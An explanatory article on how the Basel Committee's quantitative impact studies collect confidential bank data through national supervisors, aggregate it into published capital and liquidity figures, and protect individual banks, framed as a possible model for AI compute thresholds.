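# Basel Committee impact studies: how bank rules are calibrated on confidential data, and what this suggests for AI thresholds

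## What is a quantitative impact study, and what does it help to decide?

In a quantitative impact study (QIS), banks calculate from their own records what a proposed or agreed rule would require of them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees minimum standards for banks, has run such studies since at least 2001 and now repeats one every six months. Each bank's figures stay confidential, and the Committee publishes only aggregates. Anyone setting an international threshold for AI systems, such as a level of training compute above which a developer must adopt extra safeguards, also depends on numbers that companies keep confidential.

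### A committee whose decisions bind nobody

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, founded the Committee in 1974, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*. The Committee added members in 2009 and 2014, and its *Organisation and governance* now lists 45, from 28 jurisdictions. The members are institutions, so one country can hold several seats. Germany has two, for its central bank and its financial supervisor, BaFin, and the United States has four, each for a different agency. Russia's central bank is still listed but has no access to meetings. A small Secretariat, mostly staff on loan from the members, works at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel.

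The Basel Committee is not a regulator. In its Charter, the Committee (2018) disclaims any formal supranational authority and states that its decisions "do not have legal force". *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* adds that the Charter is not a treaty, the Committee has no legal personality, and agreements among its members are not formally a source of law. Yet countries inside and outside the membership widely adopt the standards. Members commit to write each standard into domestic rules, through their own rule-making process and by an agreed date. They may set stricter rules, because each standard is only a minimum.

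Members can take years to implement the standards they agree. In December 2017 they agreed the final part of Basel III, the package of standards that followed the financial crisis of 2007–09. They planned to start implementing it in January 2022, then delayed the start by a year because of the pandemic. In March 2026 about 75% of member jurisdictions had implemented the standards or would do so shortly, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

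The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS) oversees the Committee. It consists of the members' central bank governors and, where a separate agency supervises banks, the head of that agency. The GHOS appoints the Committee's chair, approves its Charter and sets the general direction of its work. The Committee seeks the group's endorsement for major decisions, as it did in 2010 for the main numbers in Basel III. Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada currently chairs the GHOS, and Erik Thedéen of Sweden's Riksbank chairs the Committee.

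The Committee decides by consensus, which probably explains much of the demand for impact figures. Each delegate can delay a standard and must later defend it at home against the banks that will bear its cost, so delegates want to know beforehand roughly how large that cost will be.

### Capital, risk weights and the ratio between them

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mainly shareholders' money and the profits the bank has kept. A bank with €100bn of loans, funded by €96bn of deposits and other debt and €4bn of capital, can lose €4bn before its creditors lose anything. The bank lends out the €4bn along with the rest of its funding, rather than setting it aside.

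The Basel rules sort capital by how well it absorbs losses. Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), mainly shares and retained earnings, is the best. Tier 1 capital is CET1 plus certain instruments with no repayment date. Total capital also includes Tier 2, largely debt whose holders rank behind the bank's other creditors.

Loans also differ in risk. A mortgage on half the value of a house is safer than an unsecured loan to a start-up, so banks must multiply each exposure by a weight that reflects its assumed risk. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). Fraud, system failures and trading losses don't involve a loan that can be weighted, so banks calculate the capital required for them directly and multiply it by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, to put it on the same scale. Credit risk accounts for most of the total requirement, around 70% for large banks.

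The capital ratio is capital divided by RWA. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) lists three Basel III minimums for it: 4.5% for CET1, 6% for Tier 1 and 8% for total capital. A conservation buffer of 2.5% comes on top of each, and global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) must hold still more. Multiplying the required ratio by RWA gives minimum required capital (MRC), an amount of money. The Committee often quotes MRC "at the target level", which includes the buffers.

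### One bank, then many

Suppose the bank above has an average risk weight of 50%. Its RWA are €50bn and its capital ratio is 4/50, or 8%. If the minimum ratio is 8%, its MRC is €4bn, which equals the capital it has.

Now suppose the Committee proposes new weights that would raise the bank's average to 60%. Its RWA would rise to €60bn, its ratio would fall to 4/60, or 6.7%, and its MRC would rise to 8% of €60bn, or €4.8bn. The bank would be €0.8bn short of its requirement, even though its borrowers have become no riskier and it has lost no money.

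A proposal can also change what counts as capital. If the same package disqualified €0.5bn of the bank's €4bn, the ratio would fall to 3.5/60, or 5.8%, and the shortfall would grow to €1.3bn. Basel III changed both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which is one reason nobody could estimate its effect from either change alone.

A QIS does this sum for many banks at the same time. Here is the example bank (Bank A) next to a larger one that the new weights happen to leave untouched, with amounts in billions of euros:

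| | Bank A | Bank B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Capital | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| RWA, current weights | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| RWA, proposed weights | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Ratio, current weights | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Ratio, proposed weights | 6.7% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| MRC at 8%, current weights | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| MRC at 8%, proposed weights | 4.8 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| Shortfall, proposed weights | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

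The ratio in the last column is the two banks' total capital divided by their total RWA, as if they were one bank, not the average of their two ratios. The Basel Committee normally computes its averages this way, as its *Results of the comprehensive quantitative impact study* (2010) explains, so bigger banks count for more. The joint ratio of 10% looks comfortable, but Bank A still has a €0.8bn shortfall that Bank B's surplus cannot cover. Nobody could work out that shortfall from the totals, so the study needs figures for each bank.

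The calculation is also deliberately static. The Committee takes the balance sheet on one date and applies the new rules in full, usually ignoring any phase-in. It makes no assumptions about later profits or how the bank would respond. In practice, Bank A could keep its profits for a few years or issue shares. It could also sell about €17bn of its loans, which would bring its RWA back to €50bn and its ratio back to 8%. The €0.8bn is therefore the gap on that date, not a forecast of how much capital the bank would raise.

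### Choosing a number, checking it, watching it

Supervisors use the results in three ways, and the distinction matters because a figure that arrives after a decision cannot have influenced it.

The most ambitious use of an impact study is calibration, which means choosing the numbers in a rule. Suppose the members like the new weights because they want Bank A's kind of lending to carry more capital, but they do not want the total requirement for the two banks to rise. The table shows it rising from €12bn to €12.8bn. Multiplying all the new RWA by 0.94 would bring the total back to €12bn and leave Bank A with a somewhat smaller gap. The study supplies this multiplier but does not show whether €12bn is enough to keep the two banks safe, so the members need other evidence and their own judgement for that. The clearest case on record is the fifth study, QIS 5. In March 2005 the Committee announced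 that it would review the calibration of Basel II, the framework it had issued in 2004, in the spring of 2006. It collected new data in the last three months of 2005 so that the review would rest on recent figures, according to the Basel Committee's *Overview of Basel II impact studies*.

A study can also check the effect of a number that the members have already chosen. The 2010 study began before the GHOS agreed the main elements of Basel III, but the report published that December is mostly a check on the agreed package. The banks' first submissions reached the Secretariat in May, and the GHOS agreed the main elements in July and September. In September the Basel Committee asked the banks for a limited set of extra data so that the report could measure the package as agreed and not just as proposed.

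Another use is monitoring, which tracks a rule as banks adopt it and operate under it. The Committee has done this since 2011 with end-June and end-December data, under the name Basel III monitoring. Monitoring can overlap with the other uses. According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III monitoring and QIS*, the half-yearly questionnaire also includes worksheets for policy work still in progress, so the same exercise can be used to study a rule that does not exist yet.

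### Neither a stress test nor a disclosure

A stress test often produces the same kind of figure as a QIS, a capital ratio lower than today's, but the supervisor keeps the rules fixed and assumes a bad economy, with rising unemployment, falling house prices and borrowers in default. If Bank A lost €1bn in such a scenario and its RWA stayed at €50bn, its ratio would fall to 6%. A QIS changes the rules and leaves economic conditions as they are, so a bank can show no shortfall in a QIS and still be in poor shape for a recession.

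Under Pillar 3 of the Basel framework, banks separately publish standard tables on their risks and capital under their own names, so that investors and creditors can judge them. When the Committee approved such tables for banks' holdings of crypto assets, it said the aim was to "enhance information availability and support market discipline" (Insurance Journal, 2024). Bank A would publish the 8% in its Pillar 3 report and give the 6.7% to its national supervisor, which passes it on to the Secretariat in confidence.

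Outside analysts cannot calculate the effect of a proposed rule from banks' published reports, because banks report under the definitions in force and a proposal comes with new ones. Suppose a draft rule sets the weight of each mortgage by the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Bank A's annual report gives total mortgage lending, and perhaps an average. To arrive at 60%, someone has to go into the loan files, sort every mortgage into the new classes, and add up the results. Only the bank can do that, and before the proposal it had no reason to. The Basel Committee (2026) is working on making Pillar 3 disclosures machine-readable, which would spare analysts much of the copying but would not supply these figures. In early 2010 CET1 was itself a new standard, and the liquidity ratios in the same package had no reporting history.

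The Basel Committee's current questionnaire instructions, *Instructions for Basel III monitoring* (2026), likewise direct banks to apply, where the template specifies it, parts of the framework that do not yet bind them at the reporting date. Some banks have not built the models for this, and the Committee accepts figures on a "best-efforts" basis. A figure in a quantitative impact study can therefore also be an estimate, but the people who make it have access to the loan files.

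Outsiders also estimated the impact of the rules in 2010. The Basel Committee warned that its own results were not comparable with these industry estimates, which tended to rely on forecasts, allowed for steps that managers might take to soften the impact, and filled in figures that banks had not published. Allowing for managers' reactions may well be the better way to predict what banks will do. The guesses about unpublished figures are the weaker part of the industry estimates, and a QIS largely replaces them with confidential data from banks.

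### The main exercises

The dates up to March 2026 come from the Committee's overview of the Basel II studies and from its monitoring report of that month.

- 2001: QIS 2 and QIS 2.5, on the second consultation paper for Basel II.
- October 2002: launch of QIS 3, a field test of the Basel II proposals ahead of the third consultation paper.
- 2004 to mid-2005: QIS 4, a set of separate national studies that used templates from the Committee.
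- October to December 2005: QIS 5, for the calibration review of Basel II.
- February 2010: start of the comprehensive QIS on Basel III, with end-2009 data; report in December 2010.
- April 2012: first half-yearly monitoring report, on end-June 2011 data.
- December 2017: report on the cumulative QIS, with end-2015 data, in the month the Committee finalised Basel III.
- March 2026: monitoring report on end-June 2025 data.
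- September 2026: results on end-2025 data, which Alves (2026), in *Basileia III*, covered for the Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico.

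## How does a bank's confidential data reach the Basel Committee?

A bank sends its figures to its national supervisor, which forwards them to the Committee's Secretariat in Basel. Neither the Committee nor the Secretariat collects data from banks directly, a rule the Committee repeated in its instructions of 2 July 2026, which cover data as of the end of June. A bank that is unsure what a definition means also asks its supervisor. Supervisors coordinate their answers through the Secretariat where necessary, so that banks in different countries get the same answer.

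### A public form with private answers

The form is an Excel workbook, now in version 5.6. The Committee's Quantitative Impact Study Working Group presumably designs it. A Secretariat official chairs the group, whose members are listed at the front of the instructions. The national members work for central banks and supervisors in 25 countries, the European Central Bank (ECB) has two seats, and the European Banking Authority and the European Commission send observers. Most of the group's members are therefore colleagues of the people who will put the questions to the banks.

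Anyone can download the workbook, the instructions, a list of frequently asked questions and the specifications of the data quality checks from the Basel Committee's website, so outsiders can see what banks are asked to report, though not their answers. Banks may not fill in the public copy and must use the one they get from their own supervisor, who has adapted it to national rules and may add instructions. The Basel Committee's *Frequently asked questions on Basel III monitoring* (2026) confirms that a bank normally calculates its current requirements under its own country's version of the Basel rules, including any additions and departures, which is why supervisors need to adapt the workbook. The layout stays the same everywhere so that the Secretariat can combine the returns.

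Suppose that Bank A, the example bank with €100bn of loans, is in a country that has not yet put the final part of Basel III into law. It gets close to the full workbook:

| Worksheets | What the bank reports |
|---|---|
| General info, Requirements | The methods it uses, its capital, its payouts to shareholders, its current ratios |
| TLAC, TLAC holdings | Capital and debt that can absorb losses if the bank fails, and its holdings of other banks' debt of this kind |
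| Leverage ratio | Capital compared with total exposures, without risk weights |
| NSFR | Stable funding compared with the assets that need it |
| Credit risk (two sheets), Securitisation | Loans under standard weights, loans under the bank's own models, and securities backed by pools of loans |
| CCR and CVA, Trading book (two sheets) | Risks from derivatives counterparties and from market prices |
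| OpRisk | Income and past losses, which determine the requirement for fraud, system failures and the like |
| Crypto | Cryptoassets the bank owns, safeguards or trades for clients |
| At year-end only | Averaged leverage figures, tests of trading models, exposures to governments |

On the sheet for loans under standard weights, a bank enters its exposures under both the current national rules and the revised framework. If all of Bank A's loans fall under standard weights, it would use this sheet to enter its current €50bn of RWA and the €60bn it would have under the new weights.

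### What the bank does with an empty cell

The colour of a cell shows who should complete it. Banks must complete the yellow cells. Green cells are for extra data provided on a best-efforts basis in some worksheets, and for items that the supervisor may request in others. White and orange cells contain formulas, which banks must not change. The supervisor completes the pink cells.

A bank that lacks a figure should leave the cell blank. The Committee forbids "na" and made-up numbers entered to clear an error message. A bank that has no business of a certain kind should enter a zero. The distinction matters because analysts can use a zero, whereas a blank may keep the bank out of the calculation.

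Banks supply data on a "best-efforts" basis, but a bank that cannot get data for a minor subsidiary asks its supervisor how to proceed. If a bank's method differs materially from the one it will eventually use, it has to explain the difference in a separate note.

One answer in the FAQ shows how the Committee wants banks to estimate missing figures. To compare methods for securitisations, the Committee asks banks to recalculate some of their holdings with a standard formula that uses *w*, the share of loans in the underlying pool that are in arrears. Somebody asked whether a bank without *w* could apply a risk weight of 1,250%, the harshest in the rules. The Committee said no, because a punitive default would bias the comparison. The bank should make its best estimate of *w* from what it knows about the pool. If it can't, it should set *w* to zero or, as a last resort, leave the field blank.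 A prudent supervisor might well prefer the 1,250% in a real capital calculation, but a study of averages needs an estimate that is about right.

The workbook tests the entries automatically. A failed test displays "No", "Warning" or "Fail", and a separate sheet lists all the results so that the bank can correct its input. For example, one test gives a warning if a bank reports a requirement under a particular method for derivatives without declaring that it uses that method. Tests like this can catch contradictions within a return, but not a wrong number that is consistent with all the others.

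### The supervisor's turn

The bank then sends the workbook to its supervisor by whatever method the two have arranged. The supervisor fills in the pink cells and a worksheet of general information about the bank, and also supplies the exchange rate for converting the bank's currency into euros.

By this point the supervisor has made several choices that affect the result. It decides which green cells a bank should fill in, and it can tell a bank to complete only parts of the workbook. The Basel rules offer two methods for property loans. One splits each loan into a safer and a riskier part, and the other gives the whole loan a single weight. The supervisor picks one method for all the banks in its country. These are small decisions, but an official in Basel who had never dealt with the banks would find them hard to make.

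The supervisor forwards the "relevant data" to the Secretariat. The Basel Committee promises to treat individual bank data as strictly confidential and not to attribute them to individual banks, in the same words as its January 2026 instructions for the previous round. It also asks banks to write any text answers in English and not to reveal their identity in them. At least some of the analysts therefore probably work with returns that don't name the bank, although a very large bank may be easy to recognise from its figures alone. The Secretariat has to do further work to keep such a bank hidden in the published totals.

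A bank would probably struggle to enforce the promise of confidentiality against the Committee, which has no legal standing. The legally binding duties of secrecy fall on the bank's supervisor, which held confidential information about the bank long before the study.

### Adding a sheet for an unsettled policy

Banks submit the worksheets for unfinished policy work with the rest of the workbook, through the same supervisors. The current examples are the sheets on cryptoassets and on exposures to governments.

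The crypto sheet has three panels. In the first, the bank reports the market value of cryptoassets that it safeguards, manages or trades for clients, and lists the five largest for each activity. The second covers liabilities, such as deposits from companies that issue stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value). The third has room for 999 rows, one for each combination of asset, instrument, activity and regulatory class, so a bank that both trades and clears the same token reports it on two rows.

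The third panel also records how banks interpret the Committee's standard for cryptoassets. For every row, the bank answers yes or no to each of the standard's four conditions. An asset that meets all four belongs in Group 1, which is for stablecoins with an effective stabilisation mechanism and for traditional assets in token form. An asset that fails any of them belongs in Group 2, and the bank has to explain which condition it failed and why. The Committee tells banks to use their best judgement, so two banks may give different answers about the same token. The Committee publishes some of the results on an interactive dashboard, which it describes in *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly while risk-based capital and leverage ratios* (2026).

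The standard already exists, but it may change. In March 2026 the GHOS endorsed a review of specific parts of it, according to the Basel Committee, and in May the Committee noted the review's progress and promised an update later in the year. Banks received the June workbook during the review. If many of them disagree about a condition, the members have a reason to redraft it.

The sheet on governments is for year-end rounds only and is optional. A bank fills it in if its supervisor asks.

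A growing number of banks complete only the crypto sheet, the government sheet at year-end, and one panel of basic information, because their countries have implemented all of Basel III. A bank that takes part in neither exercise sends no workbook. The Committee still publishes capital ratios for banks in these countries, so the figures presumably come from the regular reports that banks must file with their supervisors. Much of the monitoring is therefore becoming less voluntary, although the Committee hasn't changed its wording.

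### How voluntary is it?

The Committee describes participation as voluntary but "expects" both large international banks and smaller ones to take part, because the standards will affect them all. It had data for the end of June 2025 from 150 banks, 101 in Group 1 and 49 in Group 2.

The Committee has no penalty for a bank that does not take part. It can only exclude an incomplete return from some or all of its analyses. One bank or supervisor found some of the liquidity breakdowns difficult and asked which items were necessary to avoid exclusion. The Committee did not list them but replied that banks should fill in all relevant breakdowns on a best-efforts basis and that a blank row might distort the result. This vagueness is probably useful to the Committee, whatever the reason for it, because a bank that knew the minimum might supply only that.

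A bank with an unusual business has a reason to take part, because if it is left out, the members will choose a number without seeing how it affects banks of that type. An ordinary bank has less reason, since the sample includes others much like it. I suspect both reasons matter less than the source of the request, which is the authority that inspects the bank and approves its models.

### Europe ends the voluntary regime, then narrows it

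The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, runs its own impact study alongside the Committee's. Until 2021 it relied on a small sample of volunteers. In February 2021 the EBA (2021) decided to make participation compulsory, starting with the December 2021 data. It wanted complete and accurate figures from banks that were committed to the exercise, and a stable sample, so that changes in the average would reflect changes in the banks rather than in who took part. It also wanted more small banks, whose interests it could otherwise assess only through one-off surveys.

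When the EBA (2021) announced the decision in March, it gave the further reason that the data would help it represent the interests of EU banks effectively in the Basel Committee. Delegations can use impact figures in negotiations, and a delegation with a small sample of banks has less evidence to support its position.

The decision uses a formula to determine which banks take part, instead of letting each bank choose. Each country starts with its systemically important banks. If these hold less than 80% of the country's RWA and number fewer than 20 (30 until July 2025), the supervisor adds large banks, meaning those with at least €3bn of Tier 1 capital or €30bn of assets. If the sample is still below both thresholds, the supervisor adds small and medium-sized banks according to their type of business, except in countries with less than 0.5% of the EU's RWA. The sample then stays fixed for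 three years. The EBA publishes the banks' names, but their data remain confidential.

In exchange for making participation mandatory, the EBA asked for data once a year instead of twice and required only part of the templates. Banks report their end-December figures to their supervisor by the first Friday of April, and the supervisor has one week to send them on. When it does, it must either confirm that the data have passed rigorous checks or identify the data that have not. Corrections can be submitted until 15 June.

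Some national supervisors had no legal access to the data, so the EBA drafted a letter to demand the figures from the bank under its own legal powers. The Basel Committee cannot compel a bank in this way. Even when the EBA uses these powers, the bank sends its return to the national supervisor, which passes it to the EBA.

The compulsory part has since become less focused on Basel. The EBA (2025) widened the decision's title to include the assessment of EU mandates and the EBA's own initiatives. Most of the final Basel III rules had taken effect in the EU in January 2025, and banks' regular reports had changed to match. The EBA's *Quantitative impact study (QIS)* explains that the EBA therefore stopped publishing its Basel III monitoring report and turned to the regular reports instead. The EBA still runs its own study, partly to act as an intermediary for the Basel Committee's study.

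The EBA (2026) redrew the lists again in February 2026. From the Committee's own workbook, only the general information is still mandatory, mainly the settings that record what kind of bank it is and which methods it uses. The other compulsory sheets serve EU purposes, among them leasing, specialised lending, short-term securities financing and interest rate risk. The following are now voluntary:

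- the crypto and government sheets, and a sheet on credit spread risk, for all banks in the sample;
- the operational risk and trading book sheets, for banks in the eight EU countries with seats on the Basel Committee.

The EBA explained why the second item is voluntary. The regular reports do not yet contain all the information on these two risks. The Committee needs part of the missing information, but the EBA does not need it for any current task, so it asks for the data without requiring them. The EBA's decision does not require any end-June data either, so an EU bank that takes part in the Committee's June round does so for another reason, such as a request from its supervisor or its own willingness.

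Five years after the EBA ended the voluntary regime, most of the Committee's own worksheets are voluntary again in the EU, though compulsory regular reports now cover much of the old content. This suggests that authorities use their legal powers to collect the data they need themselves, and that worksheets only the international body wants are the first to become optional.

### Permission to pass the data on

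Bank supervisors work under secrecy laws that the Basel Committee cannot waive, so a supervisor with the power to collect data does not automatically have the right to send it abroad.

Article 58a of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive makes an explicit exception to supervisors' general duty of secrecy. Subject to conditions, it lets them share certain information with the Bank for International Settlements "for the purposes of quantitative impact studies". The information goes to the Bank, where the Committee's Secretariat works, rather than to the Committee itself. The article has applied since 27 June 2019, according to Better Regulation's *Transmission of information to international bodies* (2019). Impact studies began about 18 years earlier, so European supervisors must have relied on other grounds in the earlier rounds, perhaps the consent of banks that had volunteered. Members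 outside the EU need a basis in their own law for sharing data.

National supervisors mostly already have a legal right to the data, staff who know each bank's business well enough to question an odd figure, and the banks' confidence. The Committee would need all three to set up a central database in Basel, and banks would be giving their loan data to a body representing 28 jurisdictions. A central database would be simpler to run and would spare the Secretariat from dealing with some differences in national practice. Without one, the Committee depends on national supervisors. If a supervisor forwards nothing, the Committee's own rule prevents it from going to the bank instead.

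## How are the submissions turned into published totals that expose no bank?

The Secretariat adds up the figures for the banks in each group, as if they were one large bank, and publishes the resulting ratios and requirements. Some national officials from the working group help with the analysis in Basel. The Basel Committee has published the method in *Methodology of Basel III monitoring analyses* (2025). Most of the results now appear on interactive dashboards, alongside a short report.

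### Which banks are in the sample

Banks from 25 of the Committee's 27 member countries take part. The exceptions are Russia and Hong Kong. Hong Kong does not take part because its largest banks belong to groups that already report in other countries. Each bank reports for its whole group, and the Secretariat leaves out subsidiaries to avoid counting the same loans twice.

The sample includes nearly all Group 1 banks, which are the large international banks with more than €3bn of Tier 1 capital. In some countries, every Group 1 bank reports. The Group 1 averages are therefore close to what a full census would give. Group 2 contains all other banks, and its coverage is lower and varies by country and date. The Group 2 averages in the March 2026 report are based on 49 banks, which can hardly represent the thousands of smaller banks in the member countries.

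Fewer banks can calculate the effect of new rules than can report under current ones. Of the 101 Group 1 banks in the March report, the Basel Committee could use data from 85 to estimate the impact of the final Basel III rules: 28 in Europe, 13 in the Americas and 44 in the rest of the world. Some of these banks' data still had gaps. If a bank has no figures for the new market risk rules, for example, the Secretariat assumes that its market risk requirement will not change. This keeps the bank in the overall average but pulls the estimated impact towards zero.

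Banks in the same round don't all report figures for the same date. For the end-June round, Japanese banks supply end-March figures and Canadian banks supply end-April figures, because of their financial years.

### One composite bank

The change in minimum required capital (MRC) is the figure that the Committee quotes most often for the cost of a reform:

change in MRC = (MRC under the revised rules − MRC under the baseline) ÷ MRC under the baseline

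In the earlier two-bank example, Bank A's MRC rose by 20%, to €4.8bn, and Bank B's did not change. The simple average of the two changes is 10%, but the composite bank's MRC rose by only 6.7%, which matches neither bank's change.

The Committee's actual calculation also includes the leverage ratio, which has a basic minimum of Tier 1 capital equal to 3% of total exposures. A bank has to meet both this requirement and the risk-based one, so the larger of the two determines how much capital it needs.

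Suppose Bank C has €100bn of very safe exposures and RWA of €30bn. At the target level for Tier 1 capital, 8.5%, the risk-based rules require €2.55bn. The leverage ratio requires €3bn, so it adds €0.45bn. If new weights raise Bank C's RWA to €34bn, the risk-based requirement rises to €2.89bn and the leverage ratio adds only €0.11bn, so the bank still needs €3bn. In the Committee's charts, Bank C would have an increase of 11.3% from the risk-based rules and a decrease of 11.3% from the leverage ratio.

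The March report has the same pattern. For Group 1 banks, the risk-based rules raise Tier 1 MRC by 2.6% and the leverage ratio offsets 0.9 percentage points of that, for a total increase of 1.7%. For Group 2 banks, the risk-based rules raise it by 3.4%, but the leverage ratio offsets most of that, for a total increase of 0.8%. Someone who read only the totals would conclude that the new risk weights barely affect smaller banks.

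Neither calculation includes Pillar 2 requirements, the extra capital that a supervisor can demand from an individual bank.

### A baseline that moves

The Secretariat compares the rules that apply to a bank on the reporting date with the final Basel III rules as they will stand in 2028, fully phased in. Full phase-in can matter a lot for the output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its RWA by using its own risk models. Suppose a bank has RWA of €100bn under standard weights and €60bn under its models. In the Committee's timetable, the floor starts at 50% of the standard figure, or €50bn, and has no effect on this bank. At its final level of 72.5%, the floor raises the bank's RWA to €72.5bn. The study applies the 72.5% floor immediately, years before any bank has to meet it.

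The calculation also assumes that the bank's balance sheet stays fixed, as the 2010 studies did, although the bank has until 2028 to change its lending. Partly for this reason, the Basel Committee says the actual impact of rules not yet in force will "almost certainly be less" than its figures show.

The baseline changes whenever a country adopts the new rules. Before adoption, the study shows Bank A's MRC rising by 20% to €4.8bn. After adoption, €4.8bn is its current requirement, so the study compares that figure with itself and finds no impact. This happened on a large scale in the first half of 2025, when EU banks first reported under the EU's version of the final rules for everything except market risk. The average impact on Group 1 banks fell from 2.8% to 1.7%, which the Basel Committee attributed to progress with implementation. The impact fell because banks' current requirements already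 included more of the increase, not because the rules had become less demanding.

Once a country has adopted the final rules, the Secretariat uses the national version on both sides of the comparison. If Bank A's country chose softer weights that raised the bank's RWA to only €55bn, the study would compare €55bn with €55bn. The remaining impact would again be zero, so this measure would not show the departure from the international standard.

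### The same banks, or all of them

An average can change because the banks changed or because different banks reported. Suppose Banks A and B together have capital of €16bn and RWA of €150bn, a ratio of 10.7%. Six months later their figures are the same, but Bank D joins the sample with capital of €10bn and RWA of €50bn. The combined ratio is now 26/200, or 13%, although no bank has become stronger.

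The Committee therefore often publishes a series twice. The unbalanced data set includes every bank that reported on each date, so it would show the rise to 13%. The balanced data set includes only banks that supplied the necessary data throughout, often since June 2011, so it would still show 10.7%. In June 2025, Group 1 banks had an average CET1 ratio of 13.9% in the unbalanced set and 14.1% in the balanced one.

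The balanced set is better for following a trend, but it has its own bias. A bank that failed in 2015 without merging with another bank in the set is missing even from the years before it failed. The Secretariat also classifies each bank in the balanced set by its latest status, so a bank that grew past €3bn of Tier 1 capital last year counts as a Group 1 bank back to 2011. In the unbalanced set, the same bank changes groups, which can shift both groups' averages.

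Exchange rates cause a similar problem. The Secretariat usually converts a whole series into euros at the latest rate, so that a fall in the dollar does not appear as a fall in American banks' figures. The record also has one gap, because in June 2020 the Committee collected only regular supervisory data, to leave banks and supervisors free to deal with the pandemic. Charts that rely entirely on the monitoring exercise repeat the end-2019 figures for that date, so all of 2020's change appears in the second half.

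### The results for the end of 2025

The latest results came out on 23 September 2026. The table compares the figures that Alves reported with those in the March report, for Group 1 banks:

| | End-June 2025 | End-December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio, current rules | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| CET1 ratio, final rules in full | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| Change in Tier 1 MRC, final rules in full | +1.7% | +2.2% |
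| Leverage ratio | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Capital shortfall, final rules in full | €0.8bn | €1.2bn |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 135.0% | 136.6% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 123.8% | 123.3% |
| Total assets | €59.0trn | €69.2trn |

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it could lose in a 30-day crisis. Every bank in the sample was above the 100% minimum for this ratio and for the net stable funding ratio (NSFR in the workbook).

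Total assets rose by 17% in six months. Large banks do not grow nearly that fast, so much of the increase probably comes from banks that were not in the June figures. According to Alves, the Committee also attributed the rise in the MRC impact, from 1.7% to 2.2%, mainly to a larger sample.

Two of the rows seem to contradict each other. The final rules would have lowered Group 1 banks' CET1 ratio by 0.5 percentage points in June and 0.3 points in December, which suggests that their impact shrank, but the MRC figure suggests that it grew. The Basel Committee warns that the two measures can diverge, because not every bank has the data for both and because they treat some deductions from capital differently. These averages therefore don't show whether the final rules became more or less demanding in the second half of 2025.

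The increase looks sharper for G-SIBs. Mok (2026), in *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*, put the rise in their Tier 1 requirements at 1.8%, the highest since 2023. The March report gave 0.4% for June, which would make the increase between four- and fivefold rather than sixfold, so the Committee has probably revised the June figure to about 0.3%. The March sample included only 29 G-SIBs. One or two large banks joining or leaving the impact analysis could move their average noticeably, so the jump may have as much to do with which banks reported as with what the rules require.

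Small revisions of this kind are normal because banks resubmit data and the Secretariat updates earlier periods. Alves gives the June liquidity coverage ratio as 134.8% and the June shortfall as €0.9bn, while the March report had 135.0% and €0.8bn. The Basel Committee (2025) republished a whole set of results in November 2025, less than four weeks after their release, because one jurisdiction had corrected its data.

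Each round takes almost nine months. The Basel Committee published the end-June 2025 results on 24 March 2026, and the end-December results took about as long. The March report includes revisions received up to 3 February, so collecting and correcting the data took about seven of the nine months. The Japanese banks' figures in that report were almost a year old when it was published.

### When a total gives a bank away

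A total can reveal a bank's figure even if the publisher removes every name. In March 2026 the US banking agencies released aggregate data from banks and stated the rules they had applied to prevent this. These rules do not bind the Basel Committee, but they show the main techniques of disclosure control.

The agencies do not publish any cell with fewer than four non-zero observations. If only two banks contributed to a total, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

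A total can pass a minimum count and still closely reveal one bank's figure. Suppose five banks report 900, 3, 2, 2 and 1. All five values are non-zero, so the total of 908 passes. A reader who guesses that the largest bank reported 908 is off by 8, or less than 1%. The bank that reported 3 can subtract its own figure and guess 905, which is off by only 0.6%. More banks would hardly help if they were all small. Ten more banks reporting 1 each would raise the total to 918, still only 2% above the largest bank's figure.

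For this reason the agencies also withhold cells that a few large values dominate. Statistical offices often test for dominance by subtracting the two largest values from the total and comparing the remainder with the largest value. In the example the remainder is 5, or 0.6% of 900. If the minimum were 10%, the other three banks would have to report at least 90 between them, so this cell would be withheld.

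Readers can sometimes work out a blank cell from the rest of the table. Suppose the 908 is the figure for Europe, next to 400 for the Americas, 600 for the rest of the world and a total of 1,908. If the publisher blanks only Europe, anyone can recover the figure by subtracting the other two regions from the total. The agencies therefore blank other cells too. If the Americas figure is also blank, readers can work out only that the two regions add up to 1,308.

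The agencies also round their figures, which makes it harder to work out a bank's figure by comparing two totals. If a bank that reported 2 leaves the sample and nothing else changes, the total falls from 908 to 906, and anyone who knows which bank left can work out its figure. Rounded to the nearest ten, both totals are 910. Rounding gives the largest bank little protection, however, because 910 is only 1.1% above its figure of 900.

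Each of these protections removes information. The cells a publisher has to blank are often those where a few banks do nearly all the business, and a supervisor might well care most about those cells.

### What the Committee shows and withholds

To preserve confidentiality, the Basel Committee presents some results as box plots. A line marks the median bank, a box covers the middle half of the banks, and thin lines usually extend to the lowest and highest values. A dot marks the weighted average. The ends of the thin lines are individual banks' figures, but the chart doesn't identify the banks. In some charts, an arrow replaces values that are off the scale. The Committee also declines to give analysts and researchers more detailed data than it publishes, because of the terms on which it collected the data.

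The published results group countries into three regions: Europe, the Americas and the rest of the world. Whatever the reason, this protects the confidentiality of banks in countries with only a few large ones. The March impact analysis covered 13 banks in the Americas, where Tier 1 MRC would fall by 1.7%. Separate figures for each country in the region would have been based on a handful of banks or fewer.

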